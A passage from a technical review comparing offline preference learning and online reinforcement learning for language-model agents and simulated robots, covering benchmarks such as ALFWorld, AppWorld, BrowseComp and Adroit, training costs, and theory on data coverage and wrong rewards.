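The main results include other research agents, some before and after online training. BrowseComp-zh is a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, the set of very difficult web searches, and GAIA tests general assistants:

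| Agent | Training | GAIA | BrowseComp-zh | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B | SFT | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 |
| OffSeeker-8B | SFT, then DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 |
| WebExplorer-8B | With online training | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 |
| DeepDive-9B | SFT | – | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| DeepDive-9B | SFT, then online training | – | 15.1 | 6.3 |
| WebSailor-32B | With online training | 53.2 | 25.5 | 10.5 |
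| WebSailor-v2-30B | SFT | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | SFT, then online training | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that OffSeeker beat WebSailor-32B on BrowseComp-zh by 26.6 to 25.5 with a quarter of the parameters. But OffSeeker scored 30.0 on the same benchmark in their separate test of context length, and the gap between its two scores is larger than its lead over WebSailor-32B. OffSeeker also lost on BrowseComp-zh by 5 points to WebExplorer, an online-trained agent of the same size. Across the study's six benchmarks, it beat WebExplorer on three and lost on three.

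Agents from different teams differ in their starting models and data, so the change from SFT to the next stage is more informative than their final scores. DPO added 2.4 points to OffSeeker on BrowseComp-zh. Online training added 15.8 points to WebSailor-v2, more than a third of its final score, but lowered DeepDive's score by 0.6. OffSeeker's results therefore support offline training as a way to build a good small agent, but not the broader argument that online training adds little.

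Cost is a better argument for offline training. Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO for 50 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight attempts at each question. The searches cost about $350, at $1 per thousand. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the searches for WebExplorer's full online training cost more than $2,900, and those for DeepDive more than $4,300. Online training also depends on the search service, which may fail or limit access when hundreds of attempts run at once.

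They put the corresponding cost of training OffSeeker at zero, but this leaves out the searches that produced its data. If a run needs 15 searches, as they assume for the online agents, collecting 33,000 runs costs about $500. Four attempts give at most four pairs, so the 21,000 pairs required at least 21,000 more attempts, costing about $315. The total is more than twice the cost of the GRPO test, before counting discarded runs, the searches for writing questions or the fees for proprietary models. However, other researchers can download the offline data and train as many agents as they like without searching again.

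Search fees were also a small part of the cost of GRPO. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs, so 50 steps used between 1,070 and 1,600 GPU-hours. Even at $1 per GPU-hour, the computing would cost at least three times as much as the searches.

### Whether PPO's early failure persisted

A year after Song and colleagues' experiment, PPO worked well on ALFWorld. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, trained two Qwen2.5 models without expert runs or an initial round of SFT. The reward was 10 for success and 0 for failure, with a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid action. These are the success rates:

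| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 14.8% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| PPO | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |

Training took 150 iterations of 128 games each, or 19,200 games. For the smaller model, an iteration lasted about six minutes on two H100 processors, so the whole run took about 15 hours. Both PPO and GRPO could therefore train a model a fifth the size of Song and colleagues' Llama using a reward at the end of each game, which lasted up to 50 steps.

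The starting model's occasional successes help explain this. If all tasks are equally hard, a success rate of 4.1% means that about 28% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. The penalty for invalid actions also lets the agent learn from groups where every attempt fails.

GiGPO, the method that Feng and colleagues propose, improves on GRPO by comparing actions that different attempts took in the same state. Suppose several runs of the cooking game reach the stove with a raw pepper. One agent examines the pepper, which changes nothing, then fries it, prepares the meal and eats it. Another eats the pepper raw and loses. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.95, the three actions taken from this state have these returns:

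| Action at the stove | Discounted return | Difference from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fry the pepper | 9.03 | +3.16 |
| Examine the pepper | 8.57 | +2.71 |
| Eat the pepper raw | 0 | −5.87 |

GRPO would give examining and frying the same credit, because they belong to the same successful run. GiGPO adds the difference from the mean to GRPO's usual advantage, so frying gets slightly more. The comparison needs no extra games, because more than 65% of the states in ALFWorld training occurred more than once. Making the comparison added about half a second to each six-minute iteration. GiGPO works less well where states rarely repeat exactly, and if none repeat, it reduces to GRPO.

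Like Tree-GRPO, GiGPO gets the benefit of step-by-step comparisons from online rewards alone, provided that at least one attempt succeeds.

Later teams have repeated some of these results. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports new runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, in which GRPO finished 75.8% of ALFWorld tasks and GiGPO 85.5%, both within about 3 points of the original scores. The paper's own method, ProGPO, reached 90.1%. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method beat GRPO by 22.2 points with the smaller model and 19.3 with the larger one, which would put it at 95.0% and 96.9%.

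The evidence for PPO itself is weaker than the number of papers suggests. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (October 2026) reports a 54.4% success rate for PPO with the smaller model, with a margin of 3.1 points. Both figures, and PPO's scores on every type of chore, are identical to Feng and colleagues', so they were probably copied rather than produced by new runs. The ProGPO paper warns that its PPO figures come from earlier reports and are not a matched comparison. The evidence for PPO's recovery on ALFWorld may therefore come from a single set of experiments with three random seeds.

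Scores for newer methods also vary between papers. HGPO, another extension of GRPO, has a success rate of 92.1% in *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (2025) but 87.8% in the ProGPO reruns. Software differences may explain part of the gap, since *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), the paper that introduced HGPO, reports separate results for an old and a new version of the same training library.

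Online training can therefore work on ALFWorld, despite PPO's failure there in 2024, but Feng and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which change made it work. They used a newer model, skipped SFT and listed every permitted action in the prompt, whereas Song and colleagues' prompt gave only nine types of action and left the agent to fill in the objects. Skipping SFT is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because WebSailor-v2 improved greatly when online training followed SFT.

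### Larger groups for harder tasks

ALFWorld is now fairly easy, and AppWorld is a harder benchmark. Its agents write and run Python code to operate simulated everyday apps, often over dozens of turns, and automatic tests then check whether the apps were left in the right state. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) notes that earlier methods solved fewer than half of the tasks, and introduces an online method, LOOP.

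LOOP keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the value network's estimate with the average reward of the other attempts at the same task, which it subtracts from an attempt's reward to get its advantage. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward in AppWorld is the share of tests passed, so an agent gets credit for partial success. LOOP's results therefore provide little evidence about the sparsest rewards. Its developers also left out the hardest training tasks, which they had found harmful.

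Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, claim that such tasks do harm only because the agent makes too few attempts at them. Their reward is 1 for passing all tests and 0 otherwise, so GRPO needs groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. At a success rate of 5%, the chance of such a mixed group is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. To choose a group size, they measure the starting model's success rate on the hardest tasks and calculate how many attempts would make a mixed group likely. This remedy has limits because the required group size grows in inverse proportion to the success rate. An 80% chance of a mixed group requires about 160 attempts per task at a success rate of 1%, and about 1,600 at 0.1%.

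The CANOPY protocol is also meant to prevent the agent from drifting into a narrow set of habits while it repeats the same few tasks. It makes one update per batch, so the agent never trains on stale runs, and it keeps a KL penalty towards the starting model. It also gives every token the agent writes equal weight, so a long run in which the agent recovers from mistakes counts for more than a short one.

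Trained with this protocol and no expert runs, Qwen3-14B solved 86.9% of AppWorld's normal test tasks and 67.6% of the harder set. It gained more than 50 points over the untrained model and led the public leaderboard in February 2026. The result is strong evidence that a small agent can learn from a single reward at the end of a long task. Pu and colleagues also let the trained agent use more turns and text at test time, which may account for some of the score. They didn't compare it with a DPO agent, so the experiment doesn't show that online reward is better than offline preferences.

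Online training has not solved every such benchmark. On another test with apps, reported in *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, PPO, GRPO and GiGPO scored between 19 and 26 on one measure and between 14 and 21 on the other. The paper's own method scored only slightly higher, at 27.6 and 21.7.

### What differed besides the method

The comparisons that favour offline training differ in more than the training method:

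| Comparison | Starting model | Extra help for the winner | Account of the online settings | Live runs behind the winner's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO and PPO, Song and colleagues | Same SFT agent | Expert runs in the preference pairs | None | One per task in each round |
| BPO and GRPO, Wang, Ji and colleagues | Same base model, and the same SFT in the first stage | Tasks invented by a teacher model | None | Expert runs and repeated play |
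| OffSeeker and WebSailor-32B, Zhou and colleagues | Different models and sizes | 33,000 filtered runs, against WebSailor's own data | Left to another team | Expert runs and several attempts per question |

In the first comparison, PPO and ETO both started from an agent trained to imitate the expert, but only ETO continued to use the expert's runs afterwards. An online learner could also use them, for example by adding an SFT term to its loss. Without a test of that version, one can't tell how much of ETO's lead came from preferences and how much from more exposure to good runs.

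Whether ETO or online training used less data depends mostly on how expert runs are weighted against games. For one round of ETO on ALFWorld, Song and colleagues used 3,321 expert runs and as many runs by the agent. Feng and colleagues' agents played 19,200 games without expert demonstrations. If one demonstration counts as ten games, as Wang and Ammanabrolu assumed for their TextWorld budget, ETO used the equivalent of about 36,500 games, nearly twice as many. If demonstrations are not counted, ETO used about a sixth as many games.

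Scores from different papers can't settle which approach works better, even when the model and benchmark have the same names. In Feng and colleagues' tests, untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 14.8% of ALFWorld tasks, or 31.2% when prompted to reason before each action. In Wang, Ji and colleagues' tests, the same model completed 72.1% of seen tasks and 76.1% of unseen ones. This gap is larger than most of the training effects in either paper. The two groups' WebShop success rates also measure different things. Wang, Ji and colleagues report a success rate of 88% for an agent with an average reward of 0.53, which would be impossible if success meant a full reward of 1.

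Tuning can change a result just as much. Song and colleagues also trained ETO on WebShop with step-level pairs, which compare the expert's next action with the agent's. With the settings they used for pairs of whole runs, the average reward fell from 63.1 after SFT to 8.3. A learning rate ten times lower and a larger $\beta$ brought it back to 62.8. From the first attempt alone, step-level preferences would have looked even worse than PPO. They report no similar search for PPO, so its 22.1% on ALFWorld may reflect poor settings.

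Zhou and colleagues chose all of OffSeeker's settings by grid search but took most of the scores for competing methods from other reports. Feng and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving every online method the same settings, although settings that suit GiGPO may not suit PPO.

"Offline" also has several meanings in this work. ETO's single round on ALFWorld is offline, while its two rounds on the other tasks are semi-online. OffSeeker's preference data are also fixed before DPO begins. Both methods first require the agent to act in the live environment, so neither suits a task where a failed attempt is dangerous or expensive. Agentic-DPO avoids this risk by prompting the agent for actions without executing them.

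A fair test would give DPO and GRPO the same SFT agent, expert runs and number of live attempts, and tune both equally. Chen and Yuille's comparison of Agentic-DPO and GRPO on retail tasks meets some of these conditions, but its groups of four attempts probably limited GRPO. The untrained 9B model succeeds 16.5% of the time. At that rate, if all tasks are equally hard, 51% of groups of four would contain both successes and failures, compared with 94% of groups of 16.

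## Offline preference learning in simulated control and games

A robot that learns by trial and error can damage itself or hurt someone, so roboticists have a strong reason to train on fixed datasets. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from intensive care, where an algorithm can't try out doses on patients, but doctors can judge which recorded treatments led to good outcomes.

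Most of the experiments use simulated robots and simple games. They can train two learners on the same recorded runs, one with rewards and the other with preference comparisons, so that only the signal differs. Tests with language-model agents rarely do this, and mostly compare offline preferences with online rewards.

### Fitting a reward to recorded behaviour

The older route has two stages, neither of which requires collecting new behaviour. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) describes a version in which a person compares short segments of recorded runs, and a reward model learns from these choices through the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model then assigns a reward to every recorded step, and a standard offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the labelled data. Such algorithms usually learn a value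 function and are deliberately pessimistic, meaning they assign lower values to actions the data don't cover.

To use fewer labels, Shin and colleagues train several reward models and ask a person to compare pairs of segments on which the models disagree. If a share $p$ of the models scores the first segment higher, they measure disagreement as $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a nine-to-one split. They found this worked better than the other ways of choosing pairs they tried.

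In one of their tests, an offline agent learned a behaviour that no recorded run contained. The dataset held runs of a simple robot moving between random points in a maze, and a person preferred segments that went round the maze anticlockwise. No segment was a full circuit, but the trained robot circled the maze indefinitely by joining pieces of different runs. A fixed dataset can therefore be enough to learn a new task if it contains all the pieces. The Stanford cooking agent's data lacked some of them, because the solver's runs never included a recovery from a mistake.

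More comparisons can't supply a missing piece. Pace and colleagues show that, leaving out logarithms, the policy's shortfall from the best one is at most about

$$\frac{c_1}{\sqrt{N_o}} + \frac{c_2}{\sqrt{N_p}},$$

where $N_o$ is the number of recorded steps, $N_p$ the number of comparisons, and $c_1$ grows as the data cover good behaviour less well. Suppose both terms are 0.2. Four times as many comparisons reduce the total from 0.4 to 0.3, and even an unlimited number can't bring it below 0.2. Pace and colleagues also propose asking people to compare runs simulated in a learned model of the environment, which makes better use of each label but still depends on the recorded data for the simulation.

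### Learning the policy directly

The two-stage approach inherits the weaknesses of reward models. In *Beyond Reward*, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) argue that a single number per step may convey too little of what people want, and that the policy can exploit errors in the learned reward. A later method, *OPRIDE*, is partly a response to this overoptimisation, which the paper treats as one of two reasons offline preference learning needs so many labels.

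Kang and colleagues' alternative, OPPO, describes each run by a list of numbers, $z$. The policy learns to reproduce a recorded run when given that run's $z$. At the same time, the preferences train an ideal description, $z^*$, which should be close to those of preferred runs and far from those of rejected ones. For a preferred run $z^+$ and a rejected run $z^-$, the loss in Kang and colleagues' slides is

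$$\max\big(\ell(z^*, z^+) - \ell(z^*, z^-) + m,\; 0\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures distance and $m$ is a margin. With a margin of 1, a distance of 2 to the preferred run and 1.5 to the rejected one give a loss of 1.5. The loss reaches zero once $z^*$ is closer to the preferred run by at least the margin. After training, the policy simply acts with $z^*$ as its input.

Kang and colleagues report that OPPO outperformed earlier methods, including offline reinforcement learning with the true reward. If the preferences agree with that reward, they can't contain more information about the task than it does, so OPPO's better results probably come from how it trains the policy. Kang and colleagues chose the offline setting to leave out the difficulties of exploration, so their results can't show whether preferences are a good substitute for exploration.

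*Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL) is closer to DPO. In it, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) object to the usual assumption that people prefer the segment containing more reward. With a sparse reward, two segments that stop short of the goal both contain zero reward, so the usual model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either, even if the robot moves towards the goal in one and away from it in the other. A person would prefer the segment in which the robot moves towards the goal.

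CPL assumes instead that people prefer the segment with less *regret*, the amount by which its actions fell short of the best ones available. Suppose the goal is worth 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the robot is 10 steps away. A step towards the goal has no regret. If the robot steps away from the goal, it needs at least 12 steps in total instead of 10, so the regret is $0.9^{10} - 0.9^{12}$, or about 0.07. To judge which step is better, a person still has to know which direction leads to the goal.

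The derivation uses a form of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for varied behaviour, with weight $\alpha$. In that setting, the advantage of an action under the best policy equals $\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, where $s$ is the state. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ gives a loss that needs neither a reward model nor a value function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(S(\tau_w) - S(\tau_l)\big)\big], \qquad S(\tau) = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

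Here $\tau_w$ is the preferred segment and $\tau_l$ the rejected one. The formula resembles the DPO loss without the reference policy, but the two segments can pass through different states. With $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, $S$ is the logarithm of the probability that the policy takes all of a segment's actions. If the policy gives the two actions in $\tau_w$ probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the two in $\tau_l$ probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the implied probability of preferring $\tau_w$ is $0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10)$, or 71%.

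Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They first trained policies to imitate recorded behaviour from camera images, then fine-tuned them on preferences. CPL matched earlier methods that use reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times faster and needed a quarter of the parameters. With denser comparisons, it beat them on five of six tasks. These results support learning a policy directly from preferences over first learning a reward function and then maximising it, at least when labels are plentiful.

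With a limited dataset, CPL's loss can fall while the policy shifts probability to actions outside the dataset, a weakness it shares with DPO. Hejna and colleagues therefore also offer versions with an extra term that makes the policy more conservative.

Researchers still disagree about which parts of reinforcement learning to discard. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that existing methods often treat recorded runs as if an optimal policy had produced them, so they add information about the policy actually used. Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, keep value learning but base it on preferences. They criticise earlier algorithms for training unstably or requiring calculations that are infeasible in practice.

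### Successes paired with artificial failures

The most direct test of the Stanford claim in this field is *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset*, by Qiu, Cui and colleagues (2026). They argue that when data are limited and rewards sparse, a value function can greatly overestimate the value of situations that the data barely cover.

Offline reward maximisation can overestimate actions because a value function learns partly from its own predictions. To estimate the value of reaching a state, the algorithm typically uses the highest estimate among the actions available there. Suppose there are ten actions, all worth zero, and the network's estimates are off by about 0.1 in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.15 on average. The algorithm passes this false value back to the previous step, where it can lead the policy to choose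 actions that reach that state. An online agent would try the overestimated action, get no reward and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't, and with a sparse reward it has few real successes to outweigh the error.

Qiu and colleagues avoid the problem by not learning a value function. Their method trains the policy to prefer successful runs over recorded failures and over artificial behaviour from outside the dataset. This description and the scores below come from Paper Notes' *Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset*, a machine-written summary of the paper, so they are less reliable than the paper itself.

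The method, called PREFORL, first divides the dataset into successes and failures according to total reward. It then makes two worse versions of each successful run:

- It adds random noise to the actions, which produces behaviour that the dataset doesn't contain.
- It finds the most similar states in failed runs and substitutes the actions taken there.

The policy trains on these pairs with the CPL loss, but a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of the rejected segment. The noisy runs address CPL's weakness by raising the loss for a policy that gives high probability to unrecorded actions near a successful run.

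Qiu and colleagues tested PREFORL on Adroit, in which a simulated hand twirls a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. The scores are normalised so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert about 100. "Cloned" datasets mix human demonstrations with runs by a policy that imitates them. They also tested three simulated walking robots after converting their dense rewards into success or failure, with the cut-off at the 75th percentile. ReBRAC and CDE learn from rewards:

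| Task and dataset | ReBRAC | CDE | CPL | PREFORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human | 103.5 | 72.1 | 100.1 | 119.1 |
| Door, cloned | 1.1 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.3 |
| Hammer, cloned | 6.7 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 28.4 |
| Ball, expert | 106.6 | 102.6 | 110.2 | 111.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 42.0% | 53.0% | 85.3% | 98.0% |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 21.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 98.4% |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 0.0% | 95.2% | 47.3% | 100.0% |

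PREFORL did best on all seven of these datasets and, according to Paper Notes, on most of the others. CPL is a better test of preferences alone. It beat both reward methods on four of the seven datasets but lost to at least one of them on the other three, with a success rate of zero on hopper. Preferences alone therefore had no reliable advantage over rewards from the same data. PREFORL's advantage came from the artificial failures, which agrees with the results from language models that the choice of rejected examples can matter as much as the use of preferences.

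The size of PREFORL's lead varies greatly. On hopper, it beat CDE by 1.4 points, no more than CDE's standard deviation. On the door task, it scored more than four times as much as CPL, but its score of 16.3 is far below an expert's 100. It also did best on two of three mazes, though by small margins, averaging 2.22 successes against 2.07 on the smallest and 0.63 against 0.55 on the largest.

These tests constructed preferences without human labels, by using the reward to identify successful runs and assuming that altering a successful run makes it worse. That assumption is often reasonable, but a hand can grasp a ball from many angles, and a slightly different grip may be just as good. The method's theoretical guarantee also requires the artificial failures to cover all possible actions, which is hard to ensure for a hand with 24 joint movements.

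Qiu and colleagues also applied PREFORL to 16 MetaWorld tasks using only camera images and expert demonstrations, without rewards or recorded failures. It beat plain imitation on nearly all of them, for instance by 73.3 to 49.0 at inserting a peg. The only addition was altered copies of the demonstrations, which were assumed to be worse than the originals, so preference training can improve on imitation without any other information about the task.

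### Good policies from wrong rewards

A high score can be credited to preferences only if the benchmark needs a reward signal. Shin and colleagues replaced the recorded rewards in standard offline datasets with zeros or a constant. On many of these datasets, the trained agents did about as well as with the true rewards, or better, so a useless reward model could look excellent. The quality of the recorded behaviour mattered far more than the rewards. They recommend testing only on datasets where a trivial reward clearly worsens the agent's performance, and found that these contain either very varied behaviour or runs from several tasks.

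Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further and reversed the rewards, so that good behaviour earned the least. In the hopper task, a one-legged robot must move forward as fast as possible without falling. Agents trained with zero, random or reversed rewards often did significantly better than both the policy that had collected the data and an agent that imitated it. They sometimes beat agents trained with the true reward. Li and colleagues found similar effects with several offline algorithms on dozens of datasets.

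Li and colleagues trace this to a combination of pessimism and the way people collect data. A pessimistic algorithm treats anything outside the dataset as bad, so the agent tries to stay in situations the dataset covers. They call this a survival instinct. The hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so the agent can remain in familiar situations for a long time only by staying upright.

Suppose the agent gets zero reward for every step inside the data and a penalty of 1 when it leaves the data, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it leaves the data by falling after 100 steps, the discounted penalty is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. If it falls after 500 steps, the discounted penalty is less than 0.01. The agent therefore learns to keep its balance, even though it gets no explicit reward for balancing.

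A small grid world shows why pessimistic learning differs from imitation. The agent has to reach a key and avoid lava. Recorded runs ended early if the agent touched the lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there. With each of the three wrong rewards, a pessimistic learner reached the key, but an imitator failed. The imitator copied actions that were common in the data, including some that led to trouble later. The pessimistic learner accounted for later steps and avoided runs that ended early.

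More formally, Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \tilde r_t\Big] \quad \text{such that } \pi \text{ stays within the data},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the possibly wrong reward. If every policy that can stay within the data is good, the reward hardly affects the result. An online agent has no such constraint. Given a reversed reward, it would explore until it found the best way to avoid the key.

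Even a reward of zero at every step can be good enough when the dataset has a helpful bias, which changes how one should read the claim about sparse rewards. The results therefore support the premises about curation and fixed data more than the one about preferences. More varied data improves the best policy that an agent could learn with the right reward, but it also gives an agent with a wrong reward more ways to go wrong. Li and colleagues warn that if the data favour behaviour the user doesn't want, even the right reward may not fix it. Preference learners face the related problem of reward confusion.

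Li and colleagues suggest running every offline algorithm with both the true rewards and wrong ones, to measure how much of its score comes from the data. For PREFORL, one could do this by randomly reassigning which runs count as successes. The expert ball dataset is probably a poor test, because all four methods in the table scored between 102 and 112 on it.

The labels can also make a benchmark misleading. Researchers often create preference data from recorded rewards. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) describes how they pick random pairs of clips from D4RL, a standard dataset, and generate the labels by computer. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) points out that D4RL's rewards for the Adroit tasks include bonuses for intermediate steps. Preferences computed from those bonuses would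 give the learner information about partial progress, so comparing them with a reward for success alone would be unfair. The 2022 paper avoids the problem in its own tests by giving a reward of 1 only when the hand has achieved its goal.

### Stored preferences and live play

Online training might raise the low scores on the cloned Adroit data. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents offline for a million updates and then online for 300,000 steps. On the cloned datasets, its method finished with 121.9 for hammering and 51.1 for the door, compared with PREFORL's 28.4 and 16.3 without online training. The comparison is rough, because the online agents may have used Adroit's denser rewards. Even with online training, the method's score for moving the ball stayed at about zero, and SPOT, the algorithm it builds on, reached 84.0 for hammering but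 only 1.6 for the door.

Preference learning can also be combined with online practice. *Motif* (2023) does this in NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon and short messages describe events. A language model, Llama 2 70B, compares pairs of stored messages and chooses the one that suggests more progress. A reward model learns from these choices, and an agent then plays the game online to earn the learned reward, either alone or combined with the game's own reward.

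For instance, Llama preferred a message about a staircase to "It's solid stone", because stairs lead to new parts of the dungeon. Given an empty message and "It's solid stone", it rated neither as better. The learned reward can mark progress long before the game awards any points. This depends on the judge model's knowledge of NetHack. When the researchers asked an older language model, FLAN-T5 XXL, about the game, it described NetHack as a first-person shooter.

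*Motif*'s preferences come from a fixed set of messages, but its agent keeps producing new behaviour, so the method belongs in the same cell of the earlier table as PPO with a reward model fitted to preferences. Stored preferences can make a sparse reward denser without replacing exploration, though the Stanford claim joins the two. If such an agent succeeds, that is evidence for the judge's knowledge and not for offline training of the policy. Measuring what live play adds would require training a second agent with the same learned reward on recorded games alone.

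*Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2024) combines preferences with online play in another way. Its method, LOPE, is meant for long tasks with sparse rewards and has no separate reward model. Each round of training first improves the policy within a trust region, then adjusts it using people's preferences between whole runs, which directs exploration towards promising behaviour. Both methods use preferences as the Stanford students intended, to guide an agent that rarely receives a reward, but neither requires the agent to stop exploring.

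## When offline training is the better choice

A fixed dataset can replace exploration only if it contains what a good policy would do. In *Policy Finetuning*, Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measure how well a dataset meets this condition and use that measure to determine whether offline or online training needs fewer episodes.

### How good the data have to be

In their setting, the learner has access to a demonstrator that plays by a fixed policy $\mu$. The learner can spend an episode watching the demonstrator or playing for itself, and both count the same. The *concentrability coefficient* measures how well the demonstrator's behaviour covers that of the best policy $\pi^*$:

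$$C^* = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}.$$

Here $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that a player following policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. If the best policy always fries the pepper at step 5 and the demonstrator does so in a quarter of its runs, the ratio for that action is 4. $C^*$ is the largest such ratio. It equals 1 for a perfect demonstrator and is infinite if the demonstrator never does something the best policy does.

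To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's expected reward, the two kinds of training need about

$$n_{\text{offline}} \approx \frac{H^3 S\, C^*}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad n_{\text{online}} \approx \frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The formulas differ only in $C^*$ and $A$, so offline training needs fewer episodes roughly when $C^*$ is below the number of actions. With ten actions and $C^* = 2$, it needs about a fifth as many.

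An online learner has to try every action in each state, whereas a good demonstrator narrows the choice. In the worst case that Xie and colleagues construct, the right action is always one of the first $K$, and the demonstrator picks among those $K$ at random. The learner can see from the demonstrator's runs which $K$ actions to consider, but still has to compare them all to find the best. Xie and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can need less data than the more efficient of the two approaches, even if it combines the demonstrator's runs with its own exploration.

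In a long task, $C^*$ can be large even when the demonstrator is competent. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, one sequence of actions wins, and mistakes cannot be undone. The demonstrator then reaches the last step of the winning run only if it has made no mistakes before:

| Demonstrator's accuracy at each step | Runs without a mistake | $C^*$ | Offline episodes for each online episode, with ten actions |
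|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 12% | 8 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 87 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 1 million | 100,000 |

The break-even accuracy is about 89%. If the demonstrator could undo every mistake immediately, an accuracy of 90% would give a $C^*$ of only about 1.1. Whether mistakes are reversible can therefore matter more than how often the demonstrator makes them.

In a game without randomness where the best policy always wins, $C^*$ is at least one divided by the demonstrator's success rate. With ten actions, the offline figure in the table can therefore be lower only if the demonstrator wins more than a tenth of its games.

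The solver in the Stanford experiment always wins, so $C^*$ was 1 for the training games. This is the best possible data by that measure, so SFT's success is unsurprising. DPO had the same winning commands and still did badly, so good coverage doesn't guarantee that every offline method will work well.

These formulas are a guide to what matters, but they aren't suited to predicting actual numbers of episodes. They apply to small problems in which the learner can list every state and visit it repeatedly. A language-model agent's state is its whole history, which hardly ever repeats, so the agent has to generalise. The theory also assumes that the data include rewards, and it doesn't cover preferences. The formulas omit constants and logarithms, so a $C^*$ of 8 against ten actions is effectively a tie. The offline formula also holds only for $\varepsilon$ below $H^{-2.5}$, about 0.0006 for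 20 steps. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a second term in the bound dominates and raises the offline figure about 180-fold.

The formula for online training applies to algorithms such as UCBVI, which deliberately try actions they have rarely taken. PPO and GRPO explore mostly by chance, so on a task with rare rewards they may need far more episodes than the formula predicts. Offline training can then be the better choice even when $C^*$ is well above the number of actions.

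### Learning from a demonstrator who makes mistakes

Perfect demonstrations are not always the most useful ones. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* compares imitation with offline reinforcement learning, which also uses the recorded rewards. For tasks with a total reward of at most 1, the paper gives these upper bounds on how far each method falls short of the best policy, leaving out logarithms:

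$$\text{imitation: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{SH}{N}, \qquad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^* S H}{N}} + \frac{C^* S H}{N}.$$

$N$ is the size of the dataset. With a perfect expert, $C^* = 1$ and imitation has the better guarantee. If $SH/N$ is 0.01, the bounds are 0.01 for imitation and 0.11 for offline reinforcement learning. But an imitator also copies the expert's mistakes, and more data won't correct them. With $C^* = 1.01$ and $H = 20$, the first term of the imitation bound allows a shortfall of 0.1 however large the dataset is. Both terms for offline reinforcement learning shrink as the dataset grows.

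The paper tested this on simulated robot tasks with a reward only for success. The offline algorithm was CQL (conservative Q-learning), a pessimistic method that learns the values of actions. One set of data came from a scripted expert, and the other also contained failed attempts by a noisy version of that expert. All the datasets for a task were the same size:

| Task | Imitation, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL after tuning, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
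|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

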